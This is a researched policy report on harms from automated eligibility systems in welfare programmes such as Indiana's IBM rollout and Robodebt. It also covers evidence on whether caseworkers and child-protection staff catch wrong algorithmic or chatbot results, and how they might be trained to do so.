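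Getting Medicaid back does not make up for care that a patient has already missed. *Medicaid Unwinding Experiences in Dual-Eligible Older Adults* found that, among older adults eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid, 5.5% of those who kept Medicaid had delayed or gone without care because of cost, compared with 18.4% of those who lost it for good and 30.6% of those who lost it and got it back. The last figure may be highest because people who need a lot of care try harder to regain their cover. Penn LDI reports that fewer than a third of people with both programmes who lost Medicaid in 2023–24 re-enrolled within six months.

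### Indiana's automated welfare offices, 2007–2009

In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to automate much of its caseworkers' work. Governor Mitch Daniels had described the existing system as "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars", but Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, report that Indiana's SNAP error rates in 2007 were slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan. Their study is unusual because it measures how a failed automation project affected a whole population.

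Under the old system, a caseworker in the local office had a list of families and guided each one through the application. Under the new system, people applied online or by phone, their cases went into a computerised queue, and they spoke to a different operator each time they called. IBM processed applications and renewals, but the state still made the final decisions.

IBM also required electronic records, so people had to resubmit documents that the local offices held only on paper. One missing document could cause a denial, and people could not tell from the notices what was wrong. By early 2009, nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned the call centre to explain, but still lost her Medicaid and then her SNAP.

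The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. Indiana halted the rollout in January 2009 and decided to end the contract that December. The other 33 counties never switched, so Wu and Meyer could compare how enrolment changed in the two sets of counties. They used records of nearly 3 million recipients, linked to tax data.

This comparison matters because a recession was pushing up demand for food aid everywhere. If enrolment rose from 100 to 102 in the automated counties and from 100 to 120 in the others, automation would have reduced enrolment by 15% (102 ÷ 120 = 0.85), even though enrolment rose in both. The method assumes that both sets of counties would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their SNAP enrolment had moved in parallel for 18 years before the switch, and their enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not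 handle, did not diverge significantly afterwards.

The table shows the estimated effect on the number of people enrolled. TANF (Temporary Assistance for Needy Families) is cash aid for poor families with children.

| Programme | One year after the switch | Average over three years | Six years after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −15% | −10% | −3% (not statistically significant) |
| TANF | −24% | −19% | No difference |
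| Medicaid | −4% | −3% | −2% |

The programmes differ in how often people must prove that they still qualify. TANF families had to do so every six months and report every change of income in between, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. TANF families were also poorer, which could have explained their larger losses. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked at people who received all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, their TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% and their SNAP enrolment by 4.2%, while their Medicaid enrolment barely changed. How often people must renew therefore seems to matter more than who they are. Medicaid plans to require renewals from its expansion group every six months, as Indiana did for TANF families.

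Automation pushed needier people out of SNAP at renewal. Those who left in the automated counties had previous incomes 7.9% lower and disability rates 5.1% higher than expected from the comparison. At the application stage, automation mostly kept out people who were better off. Someone who needs help for only a few months may give up on a bad call centre, while the poorest apply anyway and then face repeated renewals.

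Together, these effects left the remaining SNAP recipients slightly poorer on average, so an official who looked only at those recipients might have concluded that automation was directing aid to the people who needed it most. SNAP enrolment also fell 8.3 percentage points more over three years in counties with high poverty.

The fall in enrolment probably includes some people who did not qualify, because SNAP overpayments in Indiana dropped sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. The study also cannot isolate the effect of the software, because Indiana handed the work to a private company, moved it to call centres and stopped assigning families a caseworker at the same time. Wu and Meyer mainly blame the lack of personal help, a low tolerance for mistakes on forms, and delays and technical faults at the call centres.

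### Debts that outlast the error

Tabak and Bhardwaj, in *Welfare Programs, Eligibility Tightening, and Financial Distress*, studied the same rollout using credit records for a representative 1% of US consumers. In the counties that switched, more debts went to collection agencies and more people went bankrupt. Property crime also increased. Bhardwaj and Tabak, in *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, also found that credit scores fell. Their data cover people in these counties whether or not they received benefits, so the average effect is probably much smaller than the effect on a family that lost its food aid.

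A false accusation of fraud can do more lasting damage. Gilman reports that more than a thousand people accused by Michigan's MiDAS system declared bankruptcy, and that others could not get homes or jobs because of damaged credit. An accusation may also remain in commercial databases after the agency withdraws it. Compensation, if it comes at all, tends to come years after the harm, as it did for Robodebt's victims.

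Some people never return to a programme. In Indiana, the gap in Medicaid enrolment persisted four years after the state scrapped the system. People may have lost trust or assumed they no longer qualified, but enrolment records do not show their reasons.

### Relatives, providers and caseworkers

When a programme withdraws help, relatives often provide it instead. During the SNAP delay, 40–48% of the households in Propel's surveys borrowed money or food from family or friends. If an algorithm wrongly cuts a woman's home care by eight hours a week and her daughter takes over, the daughter provides 416 hours of unpaid care a year. If she gives up those hours of work at $15 an hour, she loses $6,240. A successful appeal may restore her mother's care, but it does not replace the daughter's wages. The mother may also lose some of her independence, a harm that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban list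 alongside ruined credit, worse health and preventable deaths.

Clinics and hospitals lose income when a patient's cover disappears. Bensken, Dankovchik and colleagues (2025), in *Unwinding of Continuous Medicaid Coverage Among Pediatric Community Health Center Patients*, followed 450,146 children and found that 9%, or about 40,500, went from Medicaid to having no insurance. The following example shows what this could cost a clinic with 5,000 children on Medicaid:

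- Children who lose cover: 5,000 × 9% = 450
- Visits in a year, at three each: 1,350
- Lost Medicaid payments, at $150 a visit: $202,500

The clinic would lose less if the parents paid part of the bill or the state restored the child's cover from the date it ended, but it does not know whether it will be paid while the family disputes the decision. It can treat the child and risk an unpaid bill, or make the child wait. A home-care agency faces the same choice when a client's eligibility is in doubt, and it still has to pay its carers.

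Providers also spend staff time helping patients get back into Medicaid. Wu and Meyer suggest that this help may be one reason why Medicaid enrolment fell less than SNAP or TANF enrolment in Indiana. Grocery shops have no similar reason to help customers renew food aid. The providers' help protects patients, but it shifts work from the state to clinics.

Caseworkers have to deal with people the system has harmed. Indiana moved about 1,500 of its welfare agency's 2,200 employees to IBM's call centres. Many operators had too little training, yet they were often the only people a client could speak to. An operator who could not find a lost document would have taken the blame for a decision made elsewhere. Some operators fell so far behind that they recommended denying applications early to make their work look more timely. The applicants then had to reapply or appeal, which could take months.

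Robodebt staff also described exhaustion and pressure to stay silent. These accounts, mostly from interviews and legal proceedings, show that such pressure exists, but not how many caseworkers became ill or resigned because of it.

### Groups that face more errors or have less chance to correct them

Some groups suffer more because the system misjudges them more often, and others because they find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 disabled workers and 20 of every 1,000 applicants who speak little English. If appeals correct half of the errors for disabled workers and none for the other group, each group is left with 20 uncorrected errors per 1,000 people. Better eligibility rules would do more for the disabled workers, while interpreters and translated notices would help the applicants who speak little English.

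Disabled people face more errors when their eligibility depends on special categories, as in Michigan and Tennessee. People with irregular earnings face more errors when software averages their income. In Indiana, TANF enrolment fell more among cases that included an adult than among child-only cases. Adults had work requirements and more income to document. People enrolled in several programmes at once also face more checks, as new mothers in Florida did whenever they renewed their food aid.

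Correcting an error can depend on being able to use a phone. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes people in Indiana who missed interviews because they had run out of call minutes. The system also made no allowance for deaf applicants, who could not answer the calls, or for blind applicants, who could not get the forms in Braille. Disabled people may therefore be more likely to face an error and less able to challenge it. People without internet access face a similar barrier when an agency sends its questions to an online account.

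Poor mental health may be another obstacle. In *Health Characteristics of Adults Unable to Complete Medicaid Renewal*, 17% of people who had lost Medicaid over paperwork reported high levels of depression, compared with 14% of those still enrolled and 12% of those who had left for other reasons. Depression may have made the forms harder to complete, or losing Medicaid may have made people more depressed.

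Some people do not know what they need to correct. For *Purged from the Rolls* (2019), Askelson, Brady and colleagues interviewed 72 people whom Iowa had removed from Medicaid for not paying premiums, and surveyed 225. Many did not know why they had lost coverage, or even that they had owed a premium.

Research on SNAP's work rules shows how much the ability to comply matters. *Screening Out the Needy* (Cai, Kim and Leung, 2026) compared people just young enough to be covered by the rules with slightly older people who were exempt, in counties with and without the rules. The rules reduced SNAP participation by 7% without raising employment, and poorer people were more likely to drop out. These people lost aid because of a deliberate policy, not an error, but some may have been unable to meet the requirement or to prove that they had met it.

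Cai and colleagues estimate that the work rules cost participants $1.27 for every dollar the government saves. This estimate assumes, as economists often do, that people who leave a programme because of extra paperwork did not value the benefit much, so the whole cost falls on those who stay and deal with the requirements. If some people leave because they cannot comply, their lost benefits count too, and the cost rises to $2.19. A wrongful denial is more like this second case, because the person did not choose to give up the benefit.

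### How much of the harm comes from automation

Nobody can yet measure the total harm that automated errors cause, partly because few agencies count wrongful denials. The SNAP audit files that Wu and Meyer used, for example, cover only active cases. Individual stories provide some evidence, but they come mostly from people who found a lawyer or journalist.

Decisions made by people also cause harm. SNAP recipients need an interview to renew, and in *Program Recertification Costs*, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) compared households scheduled for interviews early in the month with those scheduled later. Those with later dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview and were over 20% less likely to renew, without any fault in the software. Households that lost SNAP because of a late date were as needy as the average recipient. They missed out on an average of $600 over the next year,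 and a quarter of them stayed off the programme for more than a year.

Understaffed offices can also block access. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a court case in which evidence showed that a SNAP agency's call centre and local offices were overwhelmed. Someone who cannot get through for the required interview may go without food aid even if nobody has made a wrong decision about their case.

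Some automation protects people. Many states renew Medicaid automatically when existing wage or benefit records show that a person still qualifies, so no form can get lost. In the eight months after eligibility checks resumed, the number of patients getting buprenorphine through Medicaid fell by 9.3% in states that renewed automatically more often than the median, and by 14.5% in the other states. States that renew more people automatically may also have better-run agencies, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

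Software that renews cover when the data confirm eligibility has very different effects from software that ends cover when a form is missing. To measure what a new system adds to the errors people already make, an agency could introduce it in some randomly chosen offices first and have independent reviewers check refused and closed cases in offices with and without it. Indiana's unfinished rollout happened to allow part of this comparison, but only for enrolment.

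## How well staff notice a wrong result

Agencies often defend automated decisions by saying that a person checks them, as CMS does with denials in the WISeR pilot. These checks protect people only if the reviewer notices the system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency had to reverse thousands of fraud findings even though its staff had helped make them.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

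Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when one's own knowledge or the case file contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong result. For example, a caseworker has payslips showing $1,500 a month but closes the case because the software shows $3,000. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a rent deduction that nobody entered, because the system did not flag it.

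Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a system's advice even when it is good, often after seeing the system make a mistake. If software correctly finds that an applicant qualifies through a rare disability category and the caseworker refuses her anyway, she loses her cover just as she would if the software had wrongly rejected her.

An agency cannot measure either tendency by counting how often staff agree with the software. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and staff accept 90 of its results. If they rejected exactly the ten errors, every decision is right. If they accepted all ten errors and rejected ten correct results, 20 decisions are wrong. To tell these two outcomes apart, someone has to establish the right answer in each case.

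Experiments have found different rates of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so it does not show how often people miss a problem that the system failed to flag.

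*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. The participants in those four were all experts doing tasks that resembled their jobs. Many of the other experiments used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Such experiments may exaggerate how often a caseworker would follow bad advice, but real caseworkers followed a lot of it in the experiment below.

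### The food-aid chatbot experiment

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide cases. They had about four years of experience on average.

Each person answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One question was whether an older client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment (they can). To make the questions hard, the researchers based them on mistakes that quality control reviews often find in real SNAP cases. Quality control auditors checked the answers.

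The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a simulated chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers chose which questions would come with a wrong one, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average score |
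|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Someone guessing at random would have scored 20–25%. The best chatbots raised the average score by 27 percentage points, and the worst group raised it by eight.

Caseworkers' scores nearly stopped improving once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time. They scored only three points higher with chatbots that made at most two mistakes than with chatbots that made three to nine. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, so they rejected the right answer about a third of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it reflects a lack of trust.

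The same caseworkers also accepted many wrong suggestions. On the 35 questions that some of them saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one, and 18.5% with a wrong one.

Caseworkers made both mistakes because they could not tell how good their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this rate did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

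An agency therefore cannot find out whether a tool is accurate by asking the staff who use it. The caseworkers also did not seem to spend extra time checking the suggestions. They spent about 37 seconds on a typical question, compared with 38 seconds for caseworkers without suggestions.

### How accurate a tool must be before it helps

The results make it possible to work out how often a chatbot must be right before caseworkers do better with it than without it. On easy questions, caseworkers scored 75% alone, 85.4% with a correct suggestion and 29.7% with a wrong one. If the chatbot is right a share *p* of the time, it breaks even when:

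*p* × 85.4 + (1 − *p*) × 29.7 = 75

*p* = (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7) = 0.81

On easy questions, the chatbot must be right about 81% of the time before it helps. A correct suggestion raises accuracy by only about 10 points, because most people already know the answer, while a wrong one lowers it by 45. On hard questions, people's accuracy is already low and a wrong suggestion can't reduce it much, so the chatbot needs to be right only 17% of the time.

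| Questions | Alone | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

A real chatbot could improve caseworkers' scores on hard questions but lower them on easy ones. The experiment was inspired by a chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles. That chatbot answered 85% of the study's questions correctly in multiple-choice form, but 76% when it had to answer without a list of options. If it were right 76% of the time on both easy and hard questions, caseworkers' scores would fall from 75% to about 72% on the easy ones and rise from 22% to about 55% on the hard ones. An average over all questions would not show the loss on the easy ones.

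The 81% is rough, since only four easy questions had wrong suggestions. It is also probably too high. The researchers sorted questions into easy, medium and hard by how well caseworkers without a chatbot did on them. Some will have counted as easy because the few people who answered them alone happened to do well, which inflates the 75%. For the same reason, the 17% for hard questions is probably too low.

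The calculation also weights all mistakes equally. A family may lose months of food aid if a caseworker wrongly says it does not qualify, but only an afternoon if the caseworker asks for an unnecessary document. An agency that wanted to avoid wrongful denials would need a tool with accuracy above the break-even figure.

Wrong suggestions may have been harder to catch in the experiment than they would be at work. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question and asked participants not to use Google or other outside help, and the suggestions did not quote the policy manual. But the experiment also made the chatbot look better, because participants did not have to work out what to ask it. More than a third of participants failed an attention check, although excluding them gave similar results. Each accuracy level below 96% had only five to eight participants.

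Caseworkers who decide SNAP cases have more training in SNAP than the participants, so they would probably score higher than participants when working without help, and the chatbot would have to be more accurate to break even. If they scored 80% on the easy questions without help and the other two figures stayed the same, it would have to be right 90% of the time. But caseworkers might also reject more of the wrong suggestions, which would reduce the accuracy the chatbot needs.

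### Call workers and miscalculated risk scores

Child protection staff have done better at resisting wrong results, according to evidence from real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses the family's records to score each report from 1 to 20 on how likely the child is to enter foster care or be reported again.

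A software fault then caused some database searches to wrongly return zero, so some families got the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with call workers' decisions on 11,802 reports up to the end of 2017. The fault provided a rare natural experiment, because no ethics board would let researchers show false scores to workers in real abuse cases.

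Call workers often made up for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% in the second. The call workers had therefore mostly picked families who needed help.

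Call workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked the reports with the highest scores for mandatory investigation, and a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Call workers investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake. Among reports with lower scores, there was little sign that they corrected overestimates. This weakness matters for benefits because a fraud system's false alarms are also overestimates of risk.

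Call workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They could have made these decisions mainly from the phone call and the family's records, with the score given only some weight. They did give it some weight, since they investigated 58% of the reports that would have received the mandatory mark before the tool arrived and 71% of such reports afterwards.

Good decisions in individual cases did not expose the fault either. Call workers saw only the final score, so they could not see that the software had counted a family's past reports as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest showing the figures behind the score might have revealed the problem. But call workers might also have trusted those figures and stopped looking at the original records, which were correct.

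### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides stronger evidence that staff can use a score well. Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children reported to child protection. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. For the rest, they worked as before.

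The score estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The teams heard the allegation first, then usually looked up the score, which they were free to ignore. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers used hospital records from across the state to measure the effect on children, so the results did not depend on the agency's own view of its decisions. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap in the index between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. If the score had no real effect, a difference this large would arise by chance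 a little under 5% of the time.

Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 for every 100 children. The evidence for this is slightly weaker, because such a difference would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The teams achieved this by choosing better within each range of scores, not by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have less harm on the index than the equivalent children in the comparison group, so the teams had missed fewer children in danger. The teams also mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often in their notes. The benefit came almost entirely from complicated cases, perhaps because teams with the score didn't have to piece together a long family history and had more time for the new allegation.

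Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the software had decided alone, investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, it would probably have done no better than the teams that saw the score. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children.

The trial measured whether a useful score improved decisions. It included no deliberately false scores, so it did not test whether staff would catch a wrong one. The team discussed each case so thoroughly that it would probably have been hard to mislead, but the Allegheny evidence is a more direct test.

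### Whether reviewers trust the system more about some people

A reviewer may accept a system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which researchers call selective adherence. In early experiments in the Netherlands, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The experiments found no general automation bias, so an agency that looked only at the average would have missed this pattern.

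A later round with Dutch civil servants did not find selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare-benefits scandal, which may have made the participants more alert to discrimination.

Field studies have not shown that scores make staff less fair, but the evidence that they make staff fairer is weak. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after Allegheny County introduced its tool. Later research there, which *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises, found that staff did reduce the tool's racial bias by overriding it, although they knew little about how it worked.

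In the Colorado trial, access to the score seemed to narrow the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others by 50–80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The clearest result was that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the true effect could be much smaller.

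Following a score more closely does not guarantee a fairer result. Allegheny County also introduced a tool to help decide which homeless people should get housing. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), the scores were similar across racial groups and decisions came to follow them more closely, but the racial gap in who received help did not shrink. Staff used a separate questionnaire for people whose data were poor, and the groups also differed on other conditions for housing, such as being a veteran.

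### When reviewers catch mistakes

The child-protection workers had information that the software did not. When old reports gave a family a high score but the new allegation was trivial, they could see why the score might mislead. Participants in the chatbot experiment had only their memory to check a confident suggestion against. In a benefits office, a caseworker needs evidence such as payslips to spot a wrong income figure from the software. Florida's eligibility system makes errors harder to spot by deleting the calculation behind a rejection. Easier access to the evidence can help, as it did when reviewers of court judgments used a tool that cited the relevant documents (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026)).

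Time and the effort of disagreeing also matter. A quarter of the discussions in Colorado lasted 15 minutes or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

In many offices, accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers who decide benefit claims. Officially, the caseworker has the final say, but one participant in the research pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement with the tool to colleagues who check whether it was warranted. These pressures could plausibly lead caseworkers to accept wrong results,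 but the research did not measure how often that happens. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline reports marked for mandatory investigation, but still declined a third of them.

Forecasts of what a tool will save can depend heavily on how many errors staff correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags possible mistakes before SNAP payments go out. It assumes that 80% of flags are right, that staff spend five minutes on each and that they correct 80% of the real errors they review. For every 100 flags, staff would spend just over eight hours and correct 64 errors. If rushed staff corrected only 40% of the real errors, they would correct 32 in the same time. Because the 80% correction rate is assumed, an agency would need to measure its own before relying on such a forecast.

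Staff also need to know the rules well enough to trust their own answer. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion still got 30% of the easy questions right, compared with 13% of the hard ones. But knowledge alone was not enough, because most who would have answered an easy question correctly on their own got it wrong after seeing the suggestion. The call workers in Allegheny County had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well, since they might never have practised without a score. The Michigan benefits staff who had not heard of Freedom to Work could not have recognised that the software had wrongly refused Marie Noon.

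Staff are more likely to notice an error that looks odd. A pensioner with a recorded income of $80,000 a month would make most caseworkers stop and check. But Robodebt's averages looked like ordinary wages, and a language model's mistakes are fluently worded. A system-wide fault may be especially hard to notice, because staff see the same wrong result so often that it seems normal. Colleen Taylor recognised the fault in Robodebt because she knew how to calculate a debt properly.

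Errors of omission are even harder for a reviewer to notice. The SNAP simulation assumes that software cannot detect wages from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the documents would point to them. A caseworker who assumes an unflagged case is correct will miss those wages too. Asking in the interview how the family pays its rent might reveal them.

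## Training staff to recognise errors

Many of the errors in Medicaid, debt and fraud systems looked normal to anyone who lacked one particular piece of knowledge. For example, a caseworker will think to ask how a family pays its rent only if she knows that the software cannot detect undeclared wages.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Reviewers need to know the programme's rules, especially the rare categories. A Tennessee caseworker checking Michael Hill's case could have added up his income, found it over the limit and agreed with the software. Spotting the mistake required knowing that the Disabled Adult Child category exists and that Social Security paid through a parent does not count as income under it. Few people can remember dozens of categories, so it may be more realistic to teach staff which facts mean they should check the manual, such as a disability that began in childhood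 or a recent birth.

Staff also need to know what data the system used and what it leaves out. In Florida, a caseworker who doesn't know that one wage database shows only gross pay will miss a pension contribution that would have made the applicant eligible. If the system produces a risk score, staff need to know what the score predicts. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a simulated case review in which social workers used a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. The teams were unsure how to use it, and one participant said they didn't understand the score well enough to apply it correctly. A team that mistakes such a score for a measure of present danger could dismiss an urgent report about a family with little history. De Liban says nobody in Arkansas could explain the state's care-hours algorithm. If so, the state could not have taught its staff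 how to interpret the results.

Staff who don't know about a software fault may miss it when the wrong result matches an old rule. Florida's software ended a new mother's cover after two months under a rule that had been law until 2022, so a caseworker who had not heard about the fault had little reason to object. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend telling staff about known bugs and common failures. A state like Texas, which has dozens of temporary workarounds, would need to update this information constantly.

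Finally, staff need to know how to record and report a suspected error. Allegheny County's call workers made up for many wrong scores, but this didn't expose the fault behind them. If 50 caseworkers each correct one case and tell nobody, the agency won't learn that the 50 cases have the same cause. A useful report would give the case number, the figure on the screen, the figure in the document and the rule that applies. It would also record whether the next automatic update undid the correction, as happened to the disabled client in Texas.

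### What agencies teach now

Several governments require training but say little about its content. Canada's rules are among the more specific. As of April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required federal departments to teach employees enough about a system's design and function to "review, explain and oversee" it. In the United States, a 2025 White House memo directs federal agencies to provide AI training for the people who oversee high-impact systems, according to the National Law Review. The memo does not bind the state agencies that run Medicaid and SNAP. The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers to have the necessary skills, training and authority, but *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that people disagree about what this means.

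There is little evidence about what benefit agencies teach their staff. New Jersey has given state employees an internal AI assistant and training since 2024. Rutgers' *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (2026) describes the purpose as helping staff write in plain language, analyse feedback from residents and improve their workflows. Training in how to use a tool may suit a writing assistant, but it would not prepare someone to question a denial. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that call workers in Allegheny County had "little to no opportunities" to learn about the risk score they used. The researchers, who had interviewed and observed the workers, then began designing training materials with them.

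Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say agencies should teach staff how a system reaches its results and what it can't take into account, and show them real examples of its mistakes. They also advise trainers not to describe software as if it had a mind, because staff may then overrate it. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows what the right training looks like, and that too much explanation can do harm. They want agencies to test and revise their courses.

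### The Los Angeles pilot

The closest thing to a field test in benefits work is a 14-week pilot of Nava's chatbot. It involved 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County who help people find and apply for benefits. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it. Users sent an average of 14 questions each, or one a week, and use declined over time.

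Forty per cent of respondents would recommend the chatbot to colleagues. About 29% were dissatisfied, based on the pilot's Net Promoter Score of 11, which is the percentage who would recommend the chatbot minus the percentage who were dissatisfied.

In Nava's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025), some caseworkers said they needed the chatbot so rarely that they forgot it existed. Others wanted local information, such as nearby shelters, which it did not have. Some feared passing on outdated rules and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer, which they would need to catch this kind of error.

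The heaviest users worked at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging use and colleagues helped each other. This suggests that a single session at launch is not enough, although staff at keen sites may have been more willing to attend training. Heavy use doesn't show that people were catching errors, because someone who accepts every answer would also count as a heavy user.

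The evaluation's headline result, a 40% average improvement in accuracy, comes from the randomized trial with prepared suggestions, not from the pilot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* adds that the chatbot reduced the effort of learning the rules. Chen and colleagues call this second finding inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. They write in their summary that newer staff benefit most, but give no figure. In the trial, years of experience made little difference to scores.

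### Trials of warnings, courses and feedback

Stronger evidence about training comes from medicine and laboratory tasks, so it may not carry over to benefits work.

General reminders that AI makes mistakes seem to achieve little. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After choosing each diagnosis, students read a message, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the alternative. Those who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw none. The students were already sceptical, which may have limited the warning's effect. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the wider research and also found that general warnings had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends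 to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) told participants how an AI system typically failed, which improved their accuracy overall. Participants overrode the system more often where it was known to fail, though not consistently, and trusted it more everywhere else. In a task about reviews, they apparently did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A benefits agency that warns staff about its system's errors with self-employment income would therefore also have to tell them which document to check. The extra trust elsewhere could also lead staff to miss errors that the agency's list of faults leaves out.

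People may still be misled by automated errors after a longer course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal suggestions on six cases. The other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six, and scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, they lowered scores on them by an average of about 28 points. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

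*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training did the same kind of task. Some saw only the chatbot's suggestions. Others also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each case, based on three other language models, and they scored 7.6 points higher. The trial tested both aids together, so the improvement may have come entirely from the case-by-case ratings, which are a software feature rather than training.

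Feedback has a clearer effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the chatbot that was always wrong.

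Caseworkers often get no feedback on whether their decisions were correct. A person whose cover ends by mistake may give up, or may win an appeal months later before a hearing officer the caseworker never meets. An agency could send each reversal back to the person who made the decision, but appeals reveal only the errors that somebody contested. Results from quality control reviews would show staff a more representative range of errors, provided the reviews included denials.

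### A practice file

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training with cases that the trainer knows to be wrong. Suppose a trainer gives staff the file of a woman who applied for food aid in mid-May. It contains:

- The system's result: monthly income of $2,600, over the limit of $2,200, so refuse.
- The employer's wage report for January to March: $7,800.
- A pay stub for the two weeks to 12 May: $900 before tax, and $10,500 for the year to date.

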